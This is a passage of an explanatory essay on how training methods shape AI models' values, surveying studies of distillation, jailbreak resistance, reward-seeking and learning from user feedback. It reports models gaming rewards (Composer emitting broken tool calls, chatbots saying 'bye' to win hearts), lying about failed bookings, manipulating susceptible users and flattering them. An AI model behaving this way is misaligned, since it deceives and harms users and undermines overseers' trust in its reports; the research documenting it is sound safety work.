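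The test consisted of 50 nonsensical questions, unrelated to those harms, that a careful model should challenge. One asks how to reorganize code review, assuming that programmers will soon accept all of an AI tool's suggestions because the share they accept rises by 8 percentage points every quarter. Baseten also rewrote 50 other questions so that they made sense, to catch models that reject everything.

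After on-policy distillation, the student challenged many more of the nonsensical questions, matching Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro, and still answered the sensible ones. Training on text written by the teacher brought no improvement over the original model. Neither did reinforcement learning, in which another AI model scored the student's own answers against the constitution. So in this experiment, training on the student's own states helped only when combined with token-by-token feedback.

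The two forms of distillation used the same teacher, prompts and update formula. For each token, the update is proportional to

$$(\log\pi_T-\log\pi_S)\,\nabla\log\pi_S,$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to it. Averaged over the student's text, this update reduces the reverse KL divergence. Averaged over the teacher's text, it reduces half the mean squared gap between the two log-probabilities. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they can lead to different students if training stops earlier, as it did here after 150 steps. The test was also small. With 50 questions, the sampling error in the share of questions a model challenges can be as much as 7 points.

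*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses similar training against three faults. In each case, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student. The teacher gets a prompt on which the model behaves well, and the student gets a version on which it often doesn't. To reduce flattery, for example, the teacher gets a multiple-choice question, and the student gets the same question with "THE ANSWER IS C" added, where C is wrong. The teacher then scores each token of the student's answer based on the question without the addition. In the SFT version, the student instead learns to copy answers that the teacher wrote in advance.

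On average across three models, the share of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4 percent to 11.2 percent with SFT and to 8.1 percent with on-policy training. The test questions were new but had the same form as the training questions. The result shows that the models learned what they were trained to do, but it is only weak evidence of how they would treat a user who applies pressure in some other way.

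The tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, went further beyond the training data. Both methods stopped nearly all attacks of a familiar kind. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. These attacks succeeded about 1 percent of the time against models with on-policy training and 97 percent of the time against undefended models. The paper gives inconsistent figures for SFT. Its summary says that SFT models withstood 87 percent of the attacks on average, while its results section reports that about 5 percent succeeded. On-policy training did better by either figure, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

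The third fault was failing to warn users of dangers, such as the choking risk when someone asks for a toddler's snack made with whole cherry tomatoes. Only the teacher's prompt included the relevant safety fact. The training and test facts came from different fields, so a student couldn't succeed by memorizing the training facts. On-policy training beat SFT in two of three models and matched it in the third. This is among the best evidence that the source of the states can affect a disposition outside the training data.

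However, SFT can damage a model's general abilities, which complicates these comparisons. After SFT against flattery, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 15 to 35 points lower on three tests of general ability, while on-policy training kept its scores within about 7 points of the original. SFT against jailbreaks left the same model with single-digit scores on all three tests. When one of two models has lost most of its skills, a difference in their behavior isn't good evidence of a difference in values.

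### Equally safe until the next round of training

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared students that were almost equally safe at the start. The students' teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned safe behavior during pretraining, from web text that its developers had rewritten for that purpose. The students started from an ordinary model of the same size. Shang and colleagues then trained all the models on grade-school math, which contains nothing harmful but often weakens a model's refusals. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests before and after this training.

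| Model | Compliance before math training | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Distillation on the student's own text | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| The safety-pretrained model itself | 0.16% | 0.80% |

Before the math training, the two distilled students would have scored almost the same on these tests. They had the same teacher and similar general skills, averaging 46.5 and 48.2 percent on four tests. After the same math training, the student that had learned from the teacher's text complied with three times as many harmful requests as the other.

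To find the reason, Shang and colleagues examined text in which the original model had begun to write something harmful. There, the student trained on its own answers gave much lower probabilities to harmful words than the other student did. The teacher rarely begins a harmful answer, so its text contains few examples of how to stop one, whereas the student's own text includes these bad starts. Some of the added safety may therefore come from learning to recover from a bad start rather than from a stronger disposition to refuse.

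The on-policy student's advantage over the model with ordinary safety training shrank when Shang and colleagues replaced part of the math data with harmful examples. They tested the models on a different set of harmful requests. When all the math data was harmless, the on-policy student complied with 21.4 percent of the requests and the other model with 38.4 percent. With 10 percent harmful examples, the figures rose to 51.0 and 57.4 percent. The difference disappeared once harmful examples reached 20 percent, but the safety-pretrained model still complied with only 23.2 percent of the requests at that point.

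*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student can give fewer unsafe answers than its teacher. The teacher was the original model with a written safety policy in its prompt, and the student had to follow the policy without seeing it. After on-policy training, a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe answers in 6.95 percent of cases on average, compared with 19.29 percent for its teacher. The training prompts were synthetic harmful requests, while half of the tests used disguised requests. The student's refusals extended to these, which the teacher often failed to refuse.

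SFT also reduced the rate, to 8.03 percent, so a student could do better than the prompted model without on-policy training. On-policy training had a clearer advantage over SFT on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The on-policy student answered 88.8 percent of them properly, compared with 81.6 percent for the SFT student. But another model had written the SFT answers, so the two students differed in more than the states they were trained on.

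### What else changed in each comparison

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they kept the same | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaurasia and colleagues | Source of the wrong answers | Questions, wording and settings | The wrong answers were both states and text to learn |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Source of the bad answers | Prompts and instructions | Content of the answers |
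| Baseten | Source of the states | Teacher, prompts and update formula | The quantity that the formula minimizes |
| Han and colleagues | Source of the states | Teacher and prompts | Form of the loss, and damage to skills |
| Shang and colleagues | Source of the states | Teacher, prompts and starting model | Direction of the KL divergence |
| PolicyAlign | Source of the states and labels | Starting model and safety policy | The SFT answers came from another model |

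Chaurasia and colleagues have the best-controlled comparison of data sources, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the states. Three of the distillation studies come closer, and in all three the student's own text worked better. But each also changed the training objective, which could matter, as it did in the Spanish test by Piskorz and colleagues. That test varied the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence separately. Using the same design for safety or honesty would show whether the states alone make the difference.

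The confession and distillation results are compatible because they concern different kinds of training. Training a model to copy its own old answers would probably change it little, while training it on a teacher's grades of its answers can change it a great deal in exactly the states where model and teacher disagree. None of these studies combined the two setups by putting GPT-4.1 under pressure to conceal a mistake, letting it reply, and having an honest teacher grade the reply token by token. Such training would cover the state in which the model trained on its own errors failed.

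### Opinions that SFT settles early

A chat model may get much of its outlook from text it did not write, before preference training begins. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through SFT and preference training. At many points during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

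The choice of SFT data had a strong and early effect. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, and the share was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. Neither data set was designed to teach opinions on immigration.

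Preference training on standard data changed the answers less. On abortion, none of the three methods moved any share by more than 13 points. On climate change, support rose by 20 points with one method and 27 with another. Bhatia and colleagues describe the overall changes as minimal, which seems too strong for climate change. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar opinions and differ mainly in style.

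To test this, they built a data set of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. When the labels favored the supporting answers, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. SimPO, a related method, raised it by 15. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in standard RLHF, didn't change it.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on the model's own answers, so it can't show whether on-policy training protects existing opinions. PPO was the only one of the three methods that trained on the model's own fresh answers, but it also had a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and weakening this penalty allowed larger changes. PPO also learned through a reward model, while DPO and SimPO learned from the pairs directly. The experiment does show that an opinion in a finished RLHF model may come from its demonstrations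 and have survived the preference training.

### Siding with the grader

A model trained on labels for its own states can also pick up the faults of whoever provides them. Shang and colleagues gave another student the same kind of on-policy training, but with a teacher that had learned safety only through ordinary safety training. This student complied with 1.78 percent of harmful requests before the math training and 15.82 percent after it, compared with 5.16 percent after it for the student of the safety-pretrained teacher. On-policy training with the ordinary teacher left the student about as fragile as ordinary safety training does.

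A harder problem is that a wrong goal can fit correct labels as well as the right goal does, as with the driver that brakes for the dashboard light. In one experiment, a program earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for a similar confusion in language models. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own answers, so every state is on-policy. The developers hope the model learns to do what they or its users want, but it could instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. According to Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), these two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards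 the intended behavior.

The experiment therefore created a conflict between the two goals:

1. Take versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.
2. Train each version on made-up documents, so that it comes to believe that its grader rewards one behavior while its users or developers want another.
3. Count how often it does what each party wants.

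Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. This is a difference in values in the sense used here, because it appears in a situation that the original training didn't include. The experiment shows that a long series of scores on a model's own answers can leave the wrong goal in place and even strengthen it. It doesn't show that on-policy states caused the change, because it had no comparison group trained on fixed demonstrations. The comparison also assumes that the made-up documents were equally convincing to all versions.

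In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. They predict that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. This complicates the usual advice to expose wrong rules by training in more varied states. New states can expose a driver that relies on the brake light, but a model that seeks the grader's approval also scores well on new tasks, so they don't expose it.

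## Records of learners that changed their own labels

The derivation for discarded outputs showed that a learner can end up with easier labels without containing any information about how people collect them. Evidence that this happens comes partly from simulations in which researchers let a learner influence its own data and recorded whether it did. The rest comes from companies that train products on users' reactions and have described a few cases, generally after fixing them.

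### The same score in a different training loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two tiny tests in which a learner can improve its score either by doing the task better or by changing its future data. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected error at that step. But whenever the learner guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other number will be zero at the next step. If the other number has a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces it by 1 at the next step.

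The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but it lowers the next reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner only on its immediate reward, so it should defect. They wanted it to defect, because a learner that ignores the future has no incentive to change its future data.

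With ordinary training, the learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often made the high guesses and cooperated. The loss and rewards were the same, and each copy still trained on its immediate score. But the overwriting step compares scores that the copies received on data their own behavior produced. It therefore selects on the total in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's identity, including the steering term.

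The effect appeared even when the overwriting happened after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation. A copy that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago, so it is receiving the benefit of that and looks better than its neighbors.

A single learner without a population can make the same mistake. Q-learning, set to value only the current reward, ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. When the learner keeps repeating one action, nearly every cooperation follows another and earns 0, while nearly every defection follows another and earns −0.5. Averaged over periods of both kinds, cooperating can look as good as defecting, although defecting would have earned more at every step. This failure required a favorable start, including one planted memory of a defection that went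 badly. Without it, the learner always learned to defect.

The proposed fix, *context swapping*, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step, so if a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level seen in ordinary training, although with populations of 10 and selection at every step, learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

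Context swapping did not work in a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article raises readers' interest in its topic, and how often readers visit depends on how much they like the top article. Some change in the readership is built into the simulation. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Among recommenders more than 60 percent accurate, those from population-based training had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues think swapping failed because the copies of the site became too different from one another, so what worked for one group of readers no longer suited the next. Real groups of users would probably also become different once different models had served them.

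A developer who releases several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best metrics runs much the same selection loop.

### Raters with a weakness

The learners in those tests changed which data arose. A language model can also change what its raters think or know when they give a label. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round:

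1. The current model talked with the simulated users, which were also language models.
2. Each simulated user rated the model's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations became thumbs-up examples, and the worst-rated sixteenth became thumbs-down examples.
4. The model trained on these examples with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.

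| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, and will enjoy it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

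In the therapy and political settings, the users give bad labels and the model follows them. In the booking setting, the model hides the fact that would have earned a bad rating. The advice setting is the clearest case of a learner changing a later label, because the model's first reply affects what the user does, which in turn affects the next rating.

Real users would not all reward encouragement of a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. Even when only 2 percent of the therapy users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. To do this, the model needs a strong cue about who is susceptible. Suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, the expected reward is positive only when a user shows a sign that is more than 49 times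 as common among susceptible users as among the others. The simulation supplied such signs in a short profile of each user, which described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

The cue that identified susceptible users could be arbitrary. When the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, the model learned to target users who liked red, and it learned this faster than with the profiles that mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. When nothing distinguished the users at the start, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with others. Half of the users in that test were susceptible, so a wrong guess was less of a disadvantage than it would have been if only 2 percent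 were.

Mixing in standard safety data, up to three quarters of the total, hardly reduced the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of flattery and toxicity. This would have made the model look safer than it was. Even without safety data, most of the harmful models scored about the same on these tests as the original. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all, because the tests didn't include the kind of user who triggered the behavior.

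Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognizing. Discarding a vetoed conversation only removes the reward for it, while using it as a negative example also adds a penalty. None of the filters was clearly the best across settings.

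These experiments isolate the cause well because the researchers controlled the raters, but they don't show how common such raters are. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues that found related effects with human raters in lower-stakes tasks. Later work on the same problem includes *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, from November 2026, on measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that most attempts to train manipulation away have had mixed success, and that rewarding true statements can backfire by favoring deception that is harder to detect.

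### Ways to avoid a score

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains on its real users' behavior. Its first model of this kind, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and must also decide when to suggest nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing none. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion is worth

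$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so it pays to show one only when $p$ is above 25 percent. Tab can therefore avoid being judged, but the developers chose the price. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. Since $0.79\times1.28$ is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming equal use, and saw far fewer unwanted ones.

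A high acceptance rate alone would be a poor target. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub first aimed to maximize the acceptance rate of its Copilot assistant's suggestions, which could favor many short, simple ones. GitHub then began to measure how much of the accepted code users kept, among other things.

Cursor's Composer does longer tasks, for which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a training loop that takes about five hours:

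1. Serve the current version of the model to users.
2. Collect billions of tokens from their interactions with it, and convert their reactions into rewards.
3. Update all the model's weights.
4. Test the new version for regressions, partly on CursorBench, the company's own set of programming tasks.
5. If the results are good, release it and start again.

The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that off-policy training would raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Two other problems occurred even with fresh data.

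The first came from tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or use the terminal. The pipeline originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples as negative ones. The derivation for discarded outputs led to the same remedy.

This problem is harder to avoid in a live product. That derivation showed that the pull toward invalid outputs disappears if developers subtract the average score of the retained attempts at the same task. But a user normally gets one answer to a request, so there are no other attempts to average. A simulator can run the same task many times. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the next version in simulated coding sessions, with several attempts per task. The report also mentions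 a related problem with attempts that exceed the maximum length. Some developers leave these out of training, but Du and colleagues found that outputs then grew too quickly. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving them out and kept them in.

Composer's second way to avoid a penalty was to ask clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a reply with a question and no edit avoided any penalty for bad code. Composer began to put off risky edits this way, and the share of replies with edits fell. Asking is the right response to an ambiguous request, but Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the rate of editing.

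Unlike with Tab, nobody had deliberately chosen how to score these ways of avoiding a penalty. Tab receives a score of 0 when it shows nothing, and its developers compared that score in advance with the value of a suggestion. When Composer made a broken call, it received no score because of a decision about data cleaning.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that it could avoid a negative reward if it "deliberately emitted a broken tool call". They also describe it as "recognizing" that it wouldn't be punished for code it hadn't written. They chart the editing rate over time but give no figures for broken calls and no evidence of what the model represented internally. The same behavior would result if training had only made broken calls more likely on hard tasks.

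In a live comparison with users, the training produced these changes in Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error, and the figures don't separate the effect of the two fixes from that of the rest of the training. The first measure is also hard to interpret alone, because if it is a share of the edits Composer made, putting off risky edits would raise it even if Composer's skill didn't improve. The drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is better evidence that users benefited, though it too depends on what users notice.

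Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain when a model trains on real users than in a simulator, because people who want to get work done complain, and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave a task undone, but less so for changes that users don't notice or that they even like. We know of these two cases only because Cursor detected and chose to publish them, so they don't show how many others there were.

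Later training addressed individual mistakes more directly. Cursor explains that one wrong tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. When training Composer 2.5, it therefore inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and used the model with the hint as the teacher for that turn. This form of on-policy distillation targets a known mistake, which someone has to find first.

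### Users who reward the wrong answer

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which Meta tested the effect of training its chatbot on user reactions. The reaction was a heart that users can attach to a message, which about one message in a thousand receives. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and added its score to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight given to this score, and each answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

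| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight began to end conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly sent "bye" to a user typing gibberish. Even the middle version answered one user's greeting with a goodbye. Both models trained on hearts also produced about half as many follow-up questions. They had learned to bring about the situation where people give good labels, much as Composer had learned to avoid the situation where it received bad ones.

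But the goodbyes can't account for most of the gain. About 2.1 percent more replies contained the word. If each was twice as likely as average to get a heart, the total would rise by about 2 percent, but Han, Chen and colleagues measured a rise of 28 percent. Other closing phrases could add something, but the researchers found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship advice and companionship. The version's helpfulness score fell by 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for the middle version.

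The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, and users were assigned to them at random, so this experiment shows that the weight caused the changes. Most product reports lack such a comparison, including those on the best-known case of training on user ratings.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI believes that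 together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The fault here was in the labels more than in the choice of states. Reinforcement learning trained the model on its own answers, as on-policy training should, and users' ratings supplied part of the reward. If users reward agreement, asking them to rate more of the model's answers reinforces the agreement, just as more labels from a DAgger expert who gives bad advice reinforce the bad advice. OpenAI described several changes together and called its assessment early, so its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

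Testing before the release had the same problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, none of which specifically measured flattery, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the model because users had responded well. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, adds that the company had compared several candidates. Four employees said that users preferred the chosen version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder, summarizing the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had found it too flattering.

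This comparison resembles the overwriting step in population-based training. Choosing the candidate that people returned to most would favor any trait that brings them back, including flattery, even if no candidate had been trained on return rates. The selection pressure from one choice among a handful of candidates is much weaker than in a population of hundreds, but it adds to any effect the ratings already had.

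OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery and let concerns about behavior block a release even when its metrics are good. It also plans to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should discourage flattery that people tire of. But as the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories showed, optimizing for long-term satisfaction can also reward a system for changing what its users want.

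### Whether any of this takes planning

Planning is not needed to explain any of these records. The strongest evidence comes from the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, whose learners could not plan because they were too simple to represent a forecast of their future data. The learner in the first test consists of two adjustable numbers, its two guesses, and the learner in the prisoner's dilemma consists of one number that sets how often it defects. Selection among copies, or a misleading average, was enough to produce behavior that looks like planning for the future.

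The manipulative chat models are more complex, but their conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues rewarded whole conversations, so a first reply that led to a better second rating became more likely whether or not the model had predicted that rating. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much further. When they had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning sometimes described manipulating the user, which was nearly always presented as being for the user's own good. They warn that such text may not reflect what produces the answer, and training had not included any written reasoning.

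Of these cases, Composer's looks the most like planning because it broke tool calls only on certain tasks, but a model can learn to do that without planning if hard tasks look different from easy ones. In the derivation for discarded outputs, training raised the share of invalid outputs on the hard prompt and lowered it on the easy one. A model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart will learn this pattern from its scores.

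Composer, or a more capable model, could still be predicting how its training will treat an answer. To test this, a developer could tell a model about a new discarding rule that was never applied during its training, then check whether it immediately produces more of the outputs the rule would discard. Past rewards could not have taught it that particular response. If the behavior appears only after many updates under the rule, the rewards are enough to explain it.
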